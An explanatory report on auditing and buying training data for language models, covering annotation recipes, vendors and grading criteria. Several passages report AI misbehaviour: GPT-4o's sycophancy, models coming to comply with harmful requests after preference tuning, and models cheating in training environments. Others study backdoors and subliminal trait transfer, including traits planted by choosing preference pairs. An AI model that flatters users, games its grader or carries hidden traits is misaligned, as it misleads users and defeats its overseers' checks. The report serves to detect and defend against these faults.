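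The likely cause is a difference in word frequency. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data, where workers were trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness data. Containing one of these words does not make a pair wrong, so an auditor can find the imbalance only by counting words across both parts of the dataset. A simple program can do this for all 160,800 pairs. Removing every prompt with an identity term reduced refusals of safe prompts for two of the three models, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts for all three.

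User ratings, one suspected cause of the flattery in the 2025 update to GPT-4o, can be misleading in the same way. A thumbs-up on a flattering answer accurately records that the user liked it, so checking the ratings one by one would have revealed no errors. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. OpenAI had already said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

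Auditing more ratings would not have fixed this. OpenAI said it would add a sycophancy test to its release process and treat problems with a model's general behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if user trials look good.

The goblin mentions in OpenAI's later models were easier to find because they were visible in the text. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, which led investigators to its reward signal. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words, and the signal scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets checked. A search of the training data then also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It found frogs too, but most of those mentions were legitimate, so someone needs to read the results of even a single-word search before deleting anything.

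### Traits that pass through harmless data

Even a full audit, in which careful people read every item, can miss a harmful influence that isn't in the meaning of the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too, although the data never mentions them.

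The effect extends beyond numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks, though its strength varied widely. In summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student model almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that faithful paraphrases of ordinary text can carry a preference, even when the text contradicts it. A preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference.

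A preference for one animal is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also showed that misalignment can spread this way. A team that uses a faulty model to write its instruction data could therefore check every answer, find nothing wrong and still pass on the fault. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* suggests recording which model produced each item and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This is much cheaper than reading the model's output, and anyone who buys or downloads data can at least ask where it came from.

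Preference labels can also carry traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed a trait to a model using only an LLM judge's scores. They detected no transfer when they built a judge with the same preference on a different model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) covers a more worrying case, in which someone passes on a trait just by choosing which existing preference pairs to keep. The trait also reached four models unrelated to the one used for choosing. Every pair in such a subset is genuine, so an audit of the pairs would find nothing to remove. A partial defence from the same paper is to search for a prompt that has the same effect as the data, which puts the hidden trait into words.

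The researchers chose the pairs to pass on hidden traits, so their results don't show that ordinary selection methods do this by accident. But a team that trains on a subset someone else selected should find out how they selected it.

A team's training method may matter more than how closely it reads the data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that subliminal learning is usually absent when training updates all of a model's parameters. It can be strong with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that saves memory by training a small set of added parameters. Adding more data also strengthened the effect, so using less data is safer when a team can't vouch for the model that wrote it.

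### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

A team can wait until a trained model misbehaves and then use training data attribution to look for the items responsible, instead of searching the dataset for every possible fault. The team scores every item by how much it seems to contribute to the behaviour, removes or relabels the highest-scoring ones and trains again. The scores were useful if this weakens the behaviour more than removing the same number of random items does.

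Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tested this on a fault that nobody had introduced on purpose. OLMo 2 7B, an open model, had refused certain harmful requests but began to comply with them after DPO on 378,000 preference pairs. Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between its old and new answers to 150 such requests. They then scored training pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matched this one. In many of the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request that the rejected answer refused.

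The method is cheap once someone has built the probe. The table gives the cost of scoring all 378,000 pairs.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Probe, once built | About $30 |
| Gradients, which estimate each pair's effect on training | About $320 |
| LLM judge | $500 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8 percent of the dataset, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent without hurting general performance. Swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78 percent, with a small loss in mathematics. Swapping usually works less well than removal in general data cleaning, but here many of the flagged labels were probably reversed. The largest reduction, 84 percent, came from dropping the data associated with the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers, so a record of which model wrote each answer was more useful than a score for each pair.

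Human checking also becomes affordable. Reading the 30,000 flagged pairs at $0.50 each would cost $15,000, compared with $189,000 for the whole dataset. To find the next fault, the team could rank its pairs again for little more than the cost of building another probe.

Other researchers have also found low-compute methods that work at least as well as compute-heavy ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, criticises gradient-based tracing as noisy and compute-intensive. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that simpler methods based on a model's internal activity beat influence functions, the standard gradient approach, at filtering data that causes emergent misalignment. It also reports that, on a public instruction dataset, training on the "safest" 5 percent of the data produced a model as capable as training on all of it, with less harmful behaviour.

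Tracing does not work for every behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and tried to remove habits such as using bold type, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, removing the 10 percent of examples that scored highest worked no better than removing a random 10 percent. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet the model kept using such phrases. Deleting all the bold formatting from the data did not reduce the model's use of bold type either.

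Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already picked up these habits before fine-tuning, as part of how an assistant talks. Training on coding problems alone brought out the same habits, though some were weaker. Only refusal changed when the data was filtered. This fits Goodfire's result, where the fault was also a change in what the model refused. The experiment used LoRA and 1 percent of the full dataset, so the findings may not hold for a complete training run.

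The same methods did much better on bad data that the researchers had planted. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed the 6,000 items each method ranked most suspicious.

| How they chose 6,000 items to remove | Bad items removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
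| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The LLM judge missed 163 bad items, but the fine-tuned model still gave no misaligned answers. This looks more encouraging than the results of Paulo and colleagues, probably because thousands of good examples remained in the data. But the test used standard questions, and the model might still misbehave when a conversation turns to money, as GPT-4o did when the topic was fishing. A team should therefore write test questions that resemble the items it removed.

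Some causes of misalignment lie outside the alignment data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment to pretraining documents, many of them stories about villains and domination. Bad fine-tuning data strengthens patterns the model already has, and removing every bad pair would leave them in place.

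Tracing also has to start from a behaviour that someone has noticed. Goodfire tried grouping training pairs and test prompts by their effect on the model, without specifying a fault in advance. The groups showed that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests, but Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that grouping alone would have identified the specific fault. A backdoor is even harder to trace because the model behaves normally until the trigger phrase appears. The team's best chance of finding those few hundred items is to search the entire dataset before training.

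## How do laboratories divide their annotation effort?

Published training recipes show that laboratories have changed the work they give to people. In 2022, people wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. By 2024, models wrote almost all of the data in one leading open recipe. In 2026, much of the expert work is setting tasks and writing the criteria that a model uses to grade answers.

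### From example answers to comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts and ranked several model answers to each of 33,000. If they ranked four answers per prompt, the rankings contain about 198,000 preference pairs. Another 31,000 prompts, used for reinforcement learning, needed no human labels. This modest amount of data was enough to make labellers prefer the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

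Meta collected far more comparisons than written examples for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that much of the public instruction data Meta started with lacked variety and quality. Meta set aside millions of these examples and paid vendors to write new ones, stopping after it had collected 27,540. The new examples notably improved the results.

Meta stopped collecting human-written answers partly because of a small audit. Its researchers compared 180 of these answers with those of a model trained on such data, and the model's were often just as good. They therefore moved more of the annotation effort to preference pairs and collected 1,418,091 comparisons.

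Meta collected about 51 comparisons for every written example, but this ratio does not show how it divided its spending, because it did not publish the price of either. If each comparison cost $0.50, Meta would have spent the same amount on both types of data if each written example cost about $26.

Nvidia relied much more on models. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports about 20,000 human-annotated items, half of them for SFT. The other half was HelpSteer2, which Nvidia used for reward model training and preference training. Models generated over 98 percent of the alignment data, so the full set must have contained at least a million items. The reward model helped filter and rank the synthetic data, so the 10,000 human-rated items influenced a much larger dataset.

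| Model | Human-annotated instruction examples | Human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 13,000 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | About 10,000 | About 10,000 items |

### What recent recipes contain

Nvidia also describes its newer recipes in detail. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), other companies' open models wrote most of the SFT answers. The table lists six of the larger or more carefully checked parts of the SFT data.

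| Type of data | Examples | Who wrote the answers | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without proofs | 3.7 million | DeepSeek models | Taken from an earlier Nvidia dataset |
| Competitive programming | 3.5 million | GPT-OSS-120B | Rejection of poor solutions |
| Chip design code | 1.2 million | Mostly models, starting from real designs | Syntax checks and criteria defined by people |
| Command-line tasks | 370,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Commands run in a live terminal |
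| Safety | 135,000 | Models following a written policy | Machine comparison of translations, with human spot checks |
| Code for graphics chips | 100,000 | DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B | Tests that the code compiles, works and runs fast |

These six parts contain about 9 million examples. Having people read each one once would cost $4.5 million even at $0.50 an item. Nvidia instead relied on programs and models for most of the checking. For the safety data, it translated examples into six languages, translated them back and discarded the 10 to 15 percent per language whose meaning had changed too much. People looked only at the highest- and lowest-scoring translations, to confirm that the filter was removing the right ones.

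Some filters check how a model reached its answer as well as the result. For software repairs, Nvidia discarded attempts in which the model edited code but never tested it, left debugging commands in the final version, or kept switching between edits and tests without making progress. Training on such attempts would have taught the model bad habits even when the repair worked.

Human preferences still guide the process. The reinforcement learning data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines HelpSteer3 (a successor to HelpSteer2), some synthetic safety data, and part of a public collection of users' votes between chatbot answers. A reward model then compares every pair of answers that the model being trained writes to a prompt. For the chat examples in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a model wrote several answers and a reward model chose the best.

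Nvidia turned to vendors for the hardest tasks. They helped it create research questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and a company called AfterQuery supplied office assignments that end in a finished document or spreadsheet. Even here, the vendors mainly supplied good problems, and other models carried out the tasks that Nvidia used for training.

### What laboratories do not disclose

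OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish a comparable breakdown for their current flagship models. They do not disclose how many human labels they used, how much of the data other models generated, what share of purchased data failed inspection, or the error rates of their training labels. They also do not say how they divide spending between example answers, comparisons and grading criteria. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether these laboratories favour small verified sets, full audits or a mixture.

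Vendors' contracts help keep this information private. 凤凰网 reports that Mercor's projects have code names, that contractors know the buyer only as "the client", and that contractors who work out the client's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues.

Spending totals are also vague. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate in Forbes that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure and said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. There is no separate estimate for training environments, the simulated workplaces used to train models.

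Even open recipes are incomplete. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes what Nvidia bought from vendors without giving quantities or prices, so readers can see what kind of work people did but not what it cost.

### Buying data in weekly batches

In *Futures of the data foundry business model*, published in Interconnects, Lambert describes buying preference data for Hugging Face, an open-source AI company. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including how to handle unusual cases. The buyer has to book work in popular fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead and can't easily postpone it, because the vendor has scheduled the annotators.

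Hugging Face's contract lasted six weeks, with a delivery every week. The two sides used the first weeks for calibration, correcting misunderstandings. The team hoped the data would be improving its model by week four or five, but its training process was not ready and the scores hardly moved. The deliveries continued anyway, so in the final weeks the team collected comparisons of answers from models it did not trust. Lambert thinks laboratories probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model.

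A buyer can avoid some of this waste by testing its whole process on existing data before the first delivery. It could also negotiate the right to stop after calibration, though a vendor that has reserved annotators will probably charge for that.

Meta used weekly deliveries to collect fresh comparisons with its latest models, because each new version of Llama 2 wrote different answers and a reward model trained on the old ones became less accurate. It kept 1,000 examples from each batch for testing. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection, averaging about 100,000 comparisons each, as many as the whole dataset in the running example. The reward models were still improving when collection ended.

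Checking purchased data involves testing its effect on a model as well as inspecting the labels. Meta found that data from different vendors led to markedly different models. A buyer can test this effect directly with an ablation, training one model with a vendor's data and another without it. A large laboratory can run the test on a smaller model first.

The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes testing data mixtures on a model with 4 billion parameters before training one with 120 billion. The new data weakened the small model's existing skills, so the developers added synthetic examples meant to preserve them. The model's score for following instructions then recovered from 86.1 to 88.2 percent, close to the original 88.7, but its mathematics score stayed near 81 percent, well below the original 85.8. The developers also changed other settings between runs, so these comparisons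 can help in choosing data but don't isolate its effect.

A test also needs enough questions. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an Nvidia model on a set of coding tasks from their employer, the vendor Surge AI. On one benchmark with 112 tasks, the score rose by 4.7 points, but the true effect could have been anywhere from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 9.8. A single weekly batch will usually have a smaller effect than this whole dataset did, so a buyer could easily reject a good batch or accept a useless one by chance.

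### Bad suppliers and tighter purchasing

Spot checks fail if the supplier can predict which items the buyer will read. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes an order from a Beijing laboratory for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. The laboratory paid 50 yuan (about $7.40) an item. The main contractor subcontracted the work for 30 yuan an item, and the next contractor passed it on for 12 to 15. The students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, at most 6 percent of the original price.

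According to Huxiu, buyers usually check only 3 to 5 percent of such an order, so suppliers prepare the first 5 percent carefully and fill the rest with script-generated material. A sample from the front of the delivery would look excellent, but a random sample of 400 items from the whole delivery would contain about 380 generated by scripts. The buyer should therefore wait for the complete batch and draw its own random sample.

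Some Chinese suppliers also copied reasoning in bulk from leading foreign models, formatted it lightly, added a few human checks, and sold it. A laboratory that buys this as premium data is overpaying for labels written by a model, and it may not know which one.

Purchasing became stricter in 2026. Huxiu reports that buyers now test each supplier's data separately and permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help. Another article on the site, *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), adds that laboratories have begun to calculate the return on their spending. Both articles rely heavily on unnamed sources and do not give the number of suppliers that have lost contracts.

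Some of these tests may be too crude to judge the data fairly. Huxiu also reports that buyers often judge data by eye or by training a very small model, and that one laboratory may praise a batch that another finds useless. Chance could explain some of this disagreement, but one laboratory's model may also have already learned the material in the data.

### Why experts now write grading criteria

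A grading criterion is one thing a good answer must do, such as use the exchange rate in an attached file. A verifier checks the result and may be a program or a model applying a list of criteria. Given a task, a verifier and, where needed, a simulated workplace, a model can practise repeatedly without a person reading each attempt.

In TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, Yunzhong He of Scale AI compares the criteria to a professor's marking scheme, which a teaching assistant can use to mark exams even if they could not have written it. A weaker model can likewise grade a stronger one because the expert has already supplied the knowledge.

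This changes the cost of a judgement:

cost per graded answer = cost of writing the task and criteria / answers graded + cost of machine grading

Suppose an expert at $129 an hour takes four hours to write a task and its grading criteria, which costs $516. For the same money, professionals could judge 48 answers at $10.75 each. Nvidia generates 16 answers per task in each round of reinforcement learning, so the written criteria become cheaper than professional judging after three rounds on the same task, ignoring the small cost of machine grading. After ten rounds, or 160 answers, the expert's work has cost about $3.20 per answer.

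Criteria also stay useful longer than preference labels, because a label applies only to the two answers that the annotator saw, while a good criterion applies to answers from future models as well. But a task stops being useful once a model always succeeds at it. Mehta and Chen discard groups of answers that all receive the same reward, because the model can't learn anything from such groups. Laboratories therefore pay for tasks that current models fail, and 凤凰网 describes contractors who spend hours searching for a question that a model will get wrong.

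Training against verifiers can also work better than adding example answers. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a fairly short period of reinforcement learning matched or beat heavy supervised fine-tuning in every subject tested.

The number of expert tasks can be small. EconoTimes reports that Mercor trained a large Qwen model on 1,928 of them and raised its success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. If each task took four hours to write, the set would cost about $1 million, slightly less than it would cost to have professionals read 100,000 preference pairs once. Mercor sells such tasks and reported the result itself, so a buyer has reason to repeat the test on its own work.

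Mehta and Chen trained the Nvidia model separately on five sets of expert tasks and report gains of 4.5 to 13.8 points on 12 benchmarks. Surge AI built four of the benchmarks, but scores on the other eight rose too. The paper does not give the number of tasks or their price, so readers cannot calculate the return on the spending. Training on coding tasks did not improve the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, and a gain of 6.3 points on another benchmark shrank to 1.6 when the model worked through different software.

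What a model learns depends partly on what the criteria cover. One training set contained office tasks whose criteria listed both what the model had to do and what it had to leave alone. After training on it, the model broke a rule in 32.5 percent of tasks on a separate office test, down from 37.3 percent. Another set contained only questions about documents. Training on it raised the success rate on the same test by 8 points, but the share of tasks with a broken rule rose from 34.7 to 40.0 percent.

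Building a simulated workplace takes much more work than writing a list of criteria. 凤凰网 describes teams of professionals who played the staff of an invented company and produced a hundred or more files, along with email accounts and calendars. Engineers must also keep models from cheating. Nvidia deleted the later history of each project in its software tasks, because it contained the correct repair, and blocked commands that could download it again.

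Researchers disagree about how much demand for written criteria remains. Yunzhong He sees laboratories moving from criteria for written answers to full environments, partly because vendors have already collected the easiest criteria to get. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher who builds tests from experts' real projects, thinks criteria for subjective professional judgement are still far from complete.

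### When a criterion is wrong

Unlike an error in a preference label, which affects one pair, an error in a criterion affects every answer the model writes to the task. In Nvidia's setup, that means 16 wrong grades each time the task comes up.

Long lists of criteria make such errors hard to avoid. If each criterion is wrong with probability e, the chance that a task with k criteria has at least one error is:

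chance of a faulty task = 1 − (1 − e)^k

If 2 percent of criteria are wrong, a third of tasks with 20 criteria would contain at least one mistake. *AI 数据公司凶猛* reports that some tasks have 40 or 50 criteria and a few have more than 100. At the same error rate, 55 percent of tasks with 40 criteria would contain a mistake, as would 87 percent of those with 100.

The damage depends on how the criteria become a reward. In two of their datasets, Mehta and Chen used this formula, where c is the share of criteria met and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise:

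reward = (c + 0.5a) / 1.5

With 20 sound criteria, a perfect answer earns 1 and an answer that misses one earns 0.63. If one criterion is impossible to meet, the best possible answer earns 0.63 and an answer with one real mistake earns 0.60. The difference shrinks from 0.37 to 0.03, so the model learns much less from the task. If the faulty criterion instead requires a false statement, an answer that includes it can earn 1 while the correct answer earns 0.63, so training pushes the model towards the false statement.

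Verifiers often contain mistakes. Mehta and Chen note that the latest version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks. *AI 数据公司凶猛* reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after finding serious problems in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it examined. The rate among the other 362 could be quite different, but people had already screened all 500 for quality.

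Surge AI's own criteria had faults as well. Mehta and Chen report their largest gain on GDP.pdf, a Surge AI benchmark of questions about professional documents, where the model's score rose from 10.4 to 24.2 percent after training. AI agents then reviewed the answers and judged 49 criteria broken. Mehta and Chen excluded these and regraded 27 others with clearer instructions. The scores became 12.4 percent before training and 31.0 after, so the gain grew from 13.8 to 18.6 points. These errors were in the test, not the training data, and had hidden about a quarter of the improvement.

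That correction favours the company that made it. The same OpenAI model also graded answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning which answers that grader scores highly. The model trained on office tasks gained 12.7 points on the office test, which is stronger evidence because programs check the results.

Pressure on contractors can introduce more errors. 凤凰网 interviewed a retail expert whose time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to make her questions harder for chatbots to answer. Data companies forbid this, but other contractors may do the same. A laboratory could then pay expert prices for tasks and criteria that a model helped to write, and reuse any mistakes in them throughout training.

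Because the sets are small, a second expert can check everything. Spending one hour on each of 1,928 tasks would cost about $249,000, a quarter of the estimated cost of writing them. The expert should try each criterion on several real answers, including correct ones that take an unusual approach, which a reasonable-sounding criterion may still reject.
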